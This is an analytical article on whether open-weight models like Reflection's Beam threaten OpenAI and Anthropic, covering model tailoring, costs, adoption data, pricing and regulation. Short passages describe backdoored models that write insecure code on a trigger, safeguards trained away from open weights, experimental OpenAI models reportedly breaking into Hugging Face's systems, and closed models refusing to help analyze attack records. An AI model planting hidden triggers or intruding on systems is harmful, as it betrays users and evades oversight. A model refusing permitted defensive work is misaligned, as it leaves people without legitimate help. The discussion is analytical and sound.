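GLM-5.2's scores complicate Olson's claim. Z.ai had not tailored the model to Thomson Reuters' work, yet it was only 0.3 points behind Thomson in law and 0.5 in tax, and far ahead in coding. A company that had switched to GLM-5.2 would have obtained nearly all of the legal improvement without training anything. If Beam is as good as GLM-5.2 at legal work, which nobody has shown, it would start about where Thomson finished. Training might then improve it further, though the gains would probably be smaller.

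Thomson did much better in a second test, which compared complete systems. Legal and other experts rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had written which answer. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 33% of the time, with the rest ties. But Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had only the web. Since Thomson was about level with Opus 4.8 when both had the same tools, much of its advantage probably came from the databases. Thomson Reuters could connect those to Claude as well, so private data can be very valuable without giving a company a reason to leave a closed model.

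Tailoring also made a small model more useful. Thomson-1.0-Small, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 75.2 in law, two points more than the untailored Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the small models ran at medium effort. If a company can get what it needs from a model as small as Thomson-1.0-Small, it has little reason to pay for the hardware that Beam requires.

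### Cursor

Cursor's Composer models are the clearest example of a commercial product built on open weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor trained it further, mostly on code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with the same tools the model would have in the finished product. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and good communication. It also penalized long attempts, with a smaller penalty per extra step on hard tasks than on easy ones.

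Cursor also built its own benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests Cursor examined, and the instructions are much shorter. A company that designs its own test can favor its own model, but it can also measure the work its customers do.

Composer 2.5 followed, with the same base model and recipe. Cursor published these scores, in percent:

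| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1 | not listed | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

Composer 2.5 scored close to both closed models, run at high effort settings, on CursorBench, which tests Cursor's own kind of task. It was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, which includes puzzles unlike most programming work. Outside tests support the claim that it was competitive: Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

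So Olson's claim was true of Cursor, at least for a few months. But Cursor is an unusual company. Its whole business is one kind of task, it could train on realistic versions of that task, and tests can check much of the result.

Cursor has since moved away from open weights too. SpaceX bought the company, and Cursor helped SpaceX's AI division train Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports. By 8 July, less than four months after the technical report, Cursor had removed Composer 2 from its documentation and added Grok 4.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* relays a social media claim that Composer 3 was trained from scratch, without Kimi. OpenAI and Anthropic lose the work whether Cursor builds on open weights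 or trains models with SpaceX. The move also suggests that suppliers of open models, such as Reflection, may lose their most capable users once those users can train their own.

Cursor's history also shows why a company might want to hold a model's weights, since a provider cannot cut off access to weights the company has already downloaded. IDC (2026) reported that, after the acquisition, OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November.

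### What tailoring costs

Computing can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run for the large Thomson model cost less than $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff, legal and tax experts, outside suppliers and earlier experiments. The technical team had no more than three dozen people and never used more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at once.

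A company that saved $5 million a year by replacing Claude with its own model would recover the cost of the final training run in about five weeks, but would need eight years to recover the $40 million cost of the whole program. A later imitator should pay much less, since most of the money went on research and infrastructure that the team can reuse and has partly described in public. A LoRA project for one narrow task should cost far less still. Thomson Reuters also sells products built on its models, so its return could come from sales as well as lower bills.

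Evaluation is a separate expense, and skipping it is risky. Thomson lost four points in coding even though its developers watched for such losses throughout. A company that trained Beam on customer service records could damage the coding ability it chose the model for without noticing. According to Deutscher, the release includes tools for measuring how customization changes Beam's abilities and safety guardrails. OpenAI, by contrast, scheduled its hosted service for running such tests to close on 30 November, according to its *Deprecations* page. Neither Beam's developer nor OpenAI can supply the experts who decide what a good answer looks like in the customer's field.

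The company then has to repeat some of this whenever it changes base model. LoRA add-ons are corrections to one particular set of weights, so they do not transfer to a different model. The examples, tasks and grading methods do. Tailoring pays for itself if

saving per task × tasks per month × months of use > cost of the work.

Suppose the work costs $1 million and saves 20 cents per task. If a better general model replaces the result after six months, the company needs about 833,000 tasks a month to break even. If the result lasts a year, the company needs half as many.

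Thomson's developers say their method made up for as much as seven months of progress at the leading AI companies, but development took three months, during which general models kept improving. If the same gain applied to Beam, which was about ten months behind OpenAI at release, a company that finished three months later would still be roughly six months behind. This estimate is rough because the gain depends on the task and may be much greater where a company has data that no AI developer has seen.

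### The AI factory and Shinsegae

Reflection's AI factory is meant for companies that do not have three dozen people who can train models, which is most companies. Wright described it as software that businesses use to build their own models. The customer brings its data and computing power, and Reflection provides the models. Olson did not name a hedge fund or trading firm that had built such a system.

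In March 2026 the Shinsegae Group, a South Korean retailer that owns the E-mart supermarkets, signed a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intent) with Reflection for a much larger project, a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea (Oladimeji, 2026, *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*). Shinsegae would supply the land, building, power, permits and financing. Reflection would supply the models, the engineering and chips from Nvidia (The Korea Times, 2026, *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm*).

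It is less clear who will pay Reflection, and for what. Beam's licence lets others use and resell the model without paying the company, and Reflection's hosted service was free at first. Reflection will therefore have to earn money from that service later or from projects like Shinsegae's. The Korean centre is supposed to sell cloud services and custom AI systems, which suggests other businesses would pay the joint venture and Reflection would take a share.

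Shinsegae also wants to use the technology in its own business. In April the two companies agreed to apply AI to sourcing, pricing, logistics, inventory and customer management, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*. Some of this work, such as predicting how much milk a store will sell, is mainly numerical, and retailers have long used other kinds of software for it, so a language model that did it well would not necessarily take business from OpenAI or Anthropic.

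BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure*, reporting on the March agreement, said the companies planned to set up their joint venture by the end of 2026. In September Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the partnership an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries (Lee, 2026, *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington*). But on 19 November *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026, The Korea Herald) still described both the data centre and its use in Shinsegae's shops as plans. On 4 December Edaily's *신세계, '아마존 창업자' 베이조스 AI 기업에 투자…신사업 속도* (2026) reported that Shinsegae was continuing with the data centre and had bought a stake in a different AI company, founded by Jeff Bezos.

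## Which customers would switch, and how many have

Companies could replace Claude or an OpenAI model with a cheap open-weight one well before Beam came out, and most of those that did chose a Chinese model. Beam therefore adds to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic mainly among buyers who refuse Chinese models. Such buyers exist, but there is little public evidence that any have moved to Beam.

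### Who refuses Chinese models

Capelouto and Gold described some Western buyers as unwilling or unable to use Chinese models. Of these, government agencies and defense contractors are the most likely to have no choice, because security rules can exclude a model whatever its price. Banks, which Olson mentioned alongside the Pentagon, usually have more freedom, but their staff might have to defend a Chinese model to regulators, and the savings may not be worth the trouble.

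The Pentagon had already decided to stop using Claude, so Beam cannot take that business from Anthropic. Beam could still compete with OpenAI for government work. Forlini reported that Reflection agreed in May to supply models to the Departments of Energy and War.

Many other American companies evidently don't mind using Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash use them in their services, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that Thomson Reuters was moving document-review work from Claude to the model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but built its newer Tenet model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Lawyers handle a lot of confidential material, so the Thomson Reuters and Harvey cases suggest that even customers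 who worry about their data may accept Chinese weights.

In July, Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open models, used one itself after experimental OpenAI models broke into its systems. Its staff first asked leading closed models to analyze the records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the request as hacking, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. The story appears in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection. It supports his case for open models but doesn't show that buyers need an American one, since GLM-5.2 is Chinese.

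Morgan, whose company Ollama benefits when people use Chinese models, wrote that the business leaders he speaks to worry less about where a model comes from than about where their data goes, who can see it and how long the provider keeps it. Spending estimates are consistent with his account. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that 89% of American companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. Kimi receives 61% of the total, DeepSeek 15% and GLM 11%, while Meta's older Llama models, the most popular American choice, receive 7%.

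These percentages cover only companies that already pay for open models, so they leave out the kind of customer Reflection needs, such as a bank that rejected Kimi and stayed with Claude. The 89% shows that a model's nationality has not stopped most existing buyers, but it doesn't measure how many other companies are waiting for an American model.

### Data, hidden behavior and the law

Companies have several reasons to avoid Chinese models. Self-hosting addresses only one, the risk of sending data to the developer. Buying access from an American inference provider also keeps the data from the developer, although the provider then handles it.

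Hidden behavior is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to work normally until a particular phrase or situation appears, then write insecure code. The buyer has all the model's weights but can't reliably detect such behavior by inspecting hundreds of billions of numbers, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they include the trigger. The damage a model could do depends on its access. A model that sorts documents on an isolated server can give bad answers but can't send data out, whereas a coding agent with an internet connection might do both.

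Kostanyan also raises the issues of censorship and control. A model that avoids certain political subjects is a problem for a news service, but probably not for a company using it to sort invoices.

A buyer who chooses Beam over Kimi relies on Reflection having less reason to plant hidden behavior, and on being able to sue an American company. That may be enough for a defense contractor. Hidden behavior is still no easier to detect in Beam, because its weights are no easier to read than Kimi's.

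Chinese models carry a legal risk for buyers because some developers may have trained them by distilling American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency views such distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials would look into Chinese models in the following weeks. If the government restricted a model on those grounds, a company that had built a product on it might have to switch models, even if it had never sent any data to China. The warnings do not seem to have deterred many buyers, since they came in July and the Chinese models' 89% share comes from a report based on a September survey.

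Such restrictions would help Beam against its strongest open competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could also gain, because some of the displaced customers would probably return to them.

A company may also worry that using a Chinese model would hurt its reputation. Its customers may object to the model however safely it runs, and a government supplier may find the choice too awkward to explain. Beam does remove this problem, but so do the other American open models, including Inkling 2 Small, which scores higher.

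### The dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic and OpenAI spent the summer arguing over how long a model provider should keep its customers' data. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all conversations with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Forlini quoted an adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the requirement. The adviser's firm works closely with Anthropic, which makes the complaint more believable.

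Anthropic kept records for safety reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI, which faces the same problem. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and the security tools that can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research. Together they may reveal a planned attack, but a provider that deletes everything immediately can't connect them.

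OpenAI saw a chance to win customers. On 19 August it repeated its offer of zero data retention to businesses and previewed Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), this system looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal, without the prompts or answers. The customer keeps the data on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys the customer holds.

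The promise does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, and OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report under American law.

Less than three months after the rule took effect, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had backed down. Under the planned replacement, customers with zero-retention policies will keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud companies. The change had largely resolved the original complaint by the time Reflection unveiled Beam.

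Some executives fear that a model provider will use what it learns about their businesses to build competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data, but security experts told Forlini that a provider might learn in subtler ways how its customers work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in July that customers "pay for intelligence twice", with money and with the knowledge they reveal. Alex Karp of Palantir made a similar argument. Fortune (2026) noted that the argument was good for both men's businesses, since Palantir sells software that is meant to let companies use any model without exposing what they know.

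A company can be happy with Claude's answers and still want its own model. A provider's promises about data depend on its policy, and Anthropic had changed its policy twice in one summer. Customers can also lose access. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the US government cut off global access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June. The suspension was brief, but companies abroad could do nothing about it.

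Executives call this kind of control "sovereign AI", a term that used to refer mainly to governments. Rob Gregory, the chief information security officer of the advisory firm Optiv, described it to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". A company that takes this control must secure and maintain its own model, and may get weaker results in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

Most companies can use Beam most cheaply through an inference provider, but this gives up some of the privacy of running it themselves. According to Morgan, some cheap providers reserve the right to train on whatever customers send, others store nothing, and many promise not to train on the data but keep it for some days. A company that doesn't want to rely on a provider's data policy has to run Beam itself or in a cloud environment it controls, which usually costs more.

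### Tokens and dollars

Open models' share of usage appears large. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that the week of 26 October was the 27th in a row in which Chinese models had more usage on OpenRouter than American ones.

Other platforms with more business customers show the same trend. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from live applications to many models. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks. Menlo's annual report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on 3 November, gives estimates for American companies.

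| Source | Date | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | – |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Databricks, via Blake | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks, via Blake | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2025 | 11% | 6% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Prices explain most of the difference between the last two columns. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. With 19% of the tokens, open models should therefore receive

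(0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4% of the spending,

which is the share Menlo reports. Even if they handled half of all tokens, they would receive only 16% at these prices. The price gap on Vercel is wider still: a closed-model token there costs roughly ten times as much on average.

OpenRouter's users are also unlike most large companies. Developers use the service to compare models and switch between them, which is most useful for open models that many providers sell. A company that has a direct contract with Anthropic or buys Claude through Amazon doesn't need to use OpenRouter. Menlo's figures imply that OpenRouter handles around 700 trillion tokens a month, about a twentieth of the roughly 15,000 trillion implied by Menlo's enterprise estimates.

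A few heavy users can probably move the totals on platforms like these. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that open models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 28% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. It is unlikely that enough companies changed suppliers in two months to explain the rise, since in June only about one in eight of the service's enterprise customers ran any open model in production.

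### What the surveys show

Menlo's report is the newest large enterprise survey. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September, and Menlo combined their answers with other information. The respondents control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its findings favor the company. It estimates that Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. But its estimate that open models get 4% of spending is probably about right, because Vercel found nearly the same share in its own traffic.

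Google's share fell the most in Menlo's figures, from 21% to 9%. Even if open models were already taking a lot of business from closed ones, it was not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from gaining share.

An older survey found little interest in open models among the largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a survey of technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. More than a third preferred closed models, and that preference was growing, according to The Decoder. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, sponsored the survey. The results date from January, before the rapid growth on Vercel and Databricks.

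Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks what its customers pay. Nolan reported that in July, 6.1% of the businesses buying AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. The figure doesn't count companies that run the models themselves. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Kharazian found that customers were avoiding the most expensive models. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. But they were mostly choosing Anthropic's cheaper models, so Anthropic kept them as customers.

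The 4% figure can understate the threat from open models. When a customer moves work to a model that costs a fifth as much, only a fifth of the money becomes open-model revenue, and the rest leaves the market. If companies had bought all their open-model tokens at the average closed-model price, closed-model companies would have earned about 23% more (0.19 ÷ 0.81). That is an upper limit, because companies would have bought far fewer tokens at five times the price, and some would have chosen a small closed model.

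Menlo estimates that usage of closed models rose 12.1-fold in the year to September, compared with 22.5-fold for open models. So far, open models have mainly taken work that OpenAI and Anthropic might otherwise have gained, rather than work they already had.

Individual companies have cut back, however. The financial technology firm in Morgan's article found that 85% of its spending came from engineers who used the most expensive models by default. It moved most routine engineering work to open models, kept closed ones for complex problems, and cut its token costs by 30% within two weeks. Its spending on closed models must have fallen by more than 30%, because part of the remaining bill was for open models. But the firm could have saved some of that money by making a cheaper closed model the default.

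Few companies are ready to go further and train a model on their own data. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did this in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those doing so relied on an outside partner. That is encouraging for Reflection's AI factory, but the market is still small.

### Beam's first seven weeks

Coverage between 16 October, when Reflection released Beam's weights, and early December includes no report of a company replacing Claude or an OpenAI model with Beam, and no download count or OpenRouter rank. The best-known organizations linked to Reflection, Shinsegae and the US government, signed their agreements months before the model's release.

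The surveys don't show how many customers have switched to Beam. Menlo finished polling three weeks before Beam's release. Databricks' figures run into November, but they combine all open models and the rise began in July, so there is no reason to attribute much of it to Beam.

A high download count would not show how many customers have switched. One download can serve thousands of employees or go unused, and customers of an inference provider use the model without downloading it. Usage during the free beta of Reflection's own hosted version is equally hard to interpret. Paid usage at Baseten and other providers would be better evidence.

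Seven weeks is also a short time for a large company to test a model, get approval and move work to it. TBPN Digest (2025) summarized Laskin's view that a raw model without tools for evaluation, customization and agents would not win many users. He described two main groups of likely customers: companies that like closed models but find them too expensive, and companies with specialized data that closed models have not seen. Both groups could already choose Kimi or DeepSeek, unless they refuse to use Chinese models.

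Beam would have to bring new customers to open models to do OpenAI and Anthropic much harm. Companies use 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, which at Menlo's average price cost about $4.5 billion a year. Non-Chinese models receive 11% of that spending, or roughly $500 million. Even if Beam took all of that $500 million, most of it would come from Meta's Llama and other Western open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose almost nothing.

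## How OpenAI and Anthropic can respond

OpenAI and Anthropic can respond to Beam more easily than the October argument assumes. Both were cutting prices before Reflection unveiled Beam, and both have released stronger models since. Some responses cost more than others. Offering a cheap model, in particular, can retain customers but gives up most of the revenue from them.

### Cutting prices

The table shows the main changes in price per million input and output tokens between August and November 2026. The figures come from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

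| Date | Model | Price before | Price after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 (introductory) | $2 / $10 (permanent) |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 (Fable 5.1) | $8 / $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 (GPT-6 Astra) | $8 / $40 |
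| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | $2 / $10 |

The deepest price cuts came before anyone outside Reflection had much reason to think about Beam. OpenAI told Franzen that the September prices were permanent and that more efficient inference and better reuse of stored input had made them possible.

A company that cuts its price by 20% has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue, and one that halves its price has to sell twice as many. Menlo estimated that companies' use of closed models grew 12.1-fold in a year. At that rate, use grows by 25% in about a month and doubles in a little over three months. Some of that growth would have come without price cuts, so the cuts would still cost OpenAI and Anthropic money, but their revenue doesn't have to fall.

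The effect of a price cut on profit depends on whether costs fall too. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $5 to produce. If the price drops to $8 and the cost stays the same, the seller needs 67% more volume to make the same gross profit. If the cost also drops by 20%, the seller needs only 25% more.

The November price cuts left the flagship models far more expensive than Beam. With the mix of stored input, new input and output that Artificial Analysis assumes, GPT-6.2 Astra averages $5.88 per million tokens, down from $7.70 for its predecessor, while Beam probably averages about 23 cents.

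OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Beam on price through their small models. OpenAI aims Luna at well-defined, high-volume jobs such as summarizing documents and extracting information, Sol at everyday coding and analysis, and Astra at the hardest projects. This lets it offer a low price to customers who might otherwise leave, while keeping its prices the same for everyone else.

But a cheap model recovers very little revenue. Suppose a customer spends $100 on GPT-6 Sol and could do 40% of the work with a weaker model. OpenAI loses $40 if that work goes to Beam, and $38 if it goes to Luna, which costs a twentieth as much as Sol per token (assuming Sol and Luna use the same number of tokens). The larger benefit is that the customer's software still runs on OpenAI's API, which makes it easier to sell the customer a better model later.

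### Staying ahead

A more capable model can also cost less per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $12.82 and got nearly the same score, according to Franzen. Opus costs half as much per token for new input and output, so it must have used far more tokens. The saving depends on the effort setting. At maximum effort, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

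OpenAI and Anthropic can use the same argument that Reflection makes for Beam. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

By late November, even OpenAI's mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, was ahead of the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis scored Sol higher in all six of its business fields, by one point in strategy and operations and by ten in engineering. Sol also costs less per token than the earlier Kimi K3. A customer who would consider Kimi for its quality therefore has a closed alternative at a similar or lower price.

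Staying ahead of open models is probably the most expensive response, because it requires ever larger training runs. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for those even if open models disappeared, because they also compete with Google. Its Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis tested on 18 November, narrowly beat Fable 5.2 in finance and law.

### Selling products and private access

Both companies put their new models into finished products immediately. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in its paid Claude plans and Claude Code as well as through the API, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent.

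Using fewer tokens does not lower a subscriber's bill, but it lets them, as OpenAI puts it, "get more done" within their usage limits. Because subscribers pay a fixed fee, they have no price per token to compare with Beam's.

Agents also let an AI company sell its cheap and expensive models together. In Claude Code, a cheaper model can do the work and consult Fable when it gets stuck. In a testimonial that Anthropic chose for the launch, Matt Lee, an engineer at the software company Datadog, compared Fable to an incident commander who sends faster models to gather information. If all these models are Claude models, Anthropic earns money from the easy steps that a customer might otherwise give to Beam.

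These products still have faults that a better model alone does not fix. Willison quotes a complaint from Theo Browne, who tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. He found that it managed other agents well on long tasks, but two hours into building a video game level, it stopped with a question about which of two obscurely named files another agent should write to. A rival could build a better agent product around an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi. Selling products also turns customers such as Spellbook into competitors.

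Customers who worry about control can buy both companies' models through the large clouds. Fable 5.2 is available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Astra on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds at OpenAI's price, or for 10% more if the customer wants processing in a particular region, such as the United States.

That is enough for a company mainly concerned about where its data goes, especially now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have softened their data-retention terms. But it does not give the customer the weights, so the provider or the government can still end access. In June, the US government issued its directive against Fable 5 only three days after the launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Only a company that holds a copy of a model's weights can rule this out, and Beam, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic,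 offers customers a copy.

### Releasing open weights

OpenAI has tried giving models away. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes. The larger one could run on a single 80 GB Nvidia chip and the smaller one on a laptop. In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness.

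OpenAI limited what it gave up when it released open models. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that OpenAI built them only from publicly known components, so competitors would learn nothing about its best systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the models complement its other products.

By late 2026, gpt-oss was not a serious competitor to Beam. Its larger version scores 4 on the current Intelligence Index, compared with Beam's 18, and OpenAI's flagship releases that autumn were all closed.

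OpenAI could presumably publish a much better model than Beam. Even a slightly stronger one would still be far weaker than GPT-6.2 Sol, so it would mostly put at risk revenue from Luna, which brings in little per token. Reflection would lose much more, because its model would no longer have an advantage in quality or openness. Meta already does something similar by giving away Muse Spark Open and charging for its stronger model, Muse Wonder. However, other companies could sell the model OpenAI published, and OpenAI could never withdraw it.

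Anthropic is less likely to do this. It has kept Claude's weights private and has argued publicly that releasing powerful models' weights is dangerous.

### Gizmodo's forecast

In October, Wright predicted in Gizmodo that excitement about open models would push both companies to work less on more powerful systems and more on affordability. The prediction about affordability looks right, since both companies cut the price of their best model by 20% within six weeks.

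The first half looks wrong so far. Wright assumed that the companies would have to choose between power and affordability, but each improved both in a single flagship release. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, well above the 59 that Franzen reports for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place.

It is also doubtful that open models caused the November cuts. OpenAI's cut came eight days after Anthropic's and set the same price, and the two companies' previous flagships had also matched in price. Google had unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon less than two weeks before Fable 5.2. Competition between the closed-model companies explains this pattern better than Beam does. OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol in November, although Sol is much closer to the open models in price and capability than Astra is.

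The strongest evidence for Wright is an older price cut. OpenAI halved the price of its everyday models in September, after months of reports by Axios and others that companies were moving to cheap Chinese models. The Chinese models may well have influenced the decision.

Two months is too short a time to tell whether the forecast is right. Both companies must have begun work on their November models before Beam appeared, and neither publishes how it divides its researchers and computing power between making models stronger and making them cheaper. A shift in that division might not show in their releases until 2027.

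### The warnings to Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic could also benefit if the government restricted their open competitors. In July Axios reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competition.

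Their opponents replied on 24 July with Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Reflection. The letter concedes Amodei's main point, that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues against prohibition for three reasons. Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Outside researchers can examine open models and find their flaws. Closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

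The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Reflection's business depends on being allowed to publish weights.

OpenAI's position is unclear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Microsoft's later copy of the letter has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company supports open source within a "national framework", but did not explain how that would work.

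Anthropic has at least supported rules that would bind itself. It backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the state to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Anthropic's support counts against the view that its concern is purely commercial, though a large company can afford such tests more easily than a startup can.

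### The August exemption

The White House left open models out of its security reviews, but the reviews are voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order in June calling for tests of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials described the resulting framework to AI companies. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) also reported the exemption.

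These accounts rely mostly on unnamed people who knew about the meetings. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption may not last, because officials said they were considering adding open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

A developer that takes part in the review gives the government its model for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. The review is optional, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky.

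A month's delay could be expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and a competitor might release something better while the government is testing. Reflection avoids the delay, but Beam would probably have avoided it even without the exemption, because it is far behind the state of the art.

The secrecy may also help the large companies. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the government later extends the rules to open models, OpenAI and Anthropic will already know what the rules require.

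### The safety argument on its merits

Amodei's argument is strong for the most capable models. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 lacks them and is available only to approved organizations (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). A developer cannot enforce this distinction after publishing the weights, because users can train the safeguards away.

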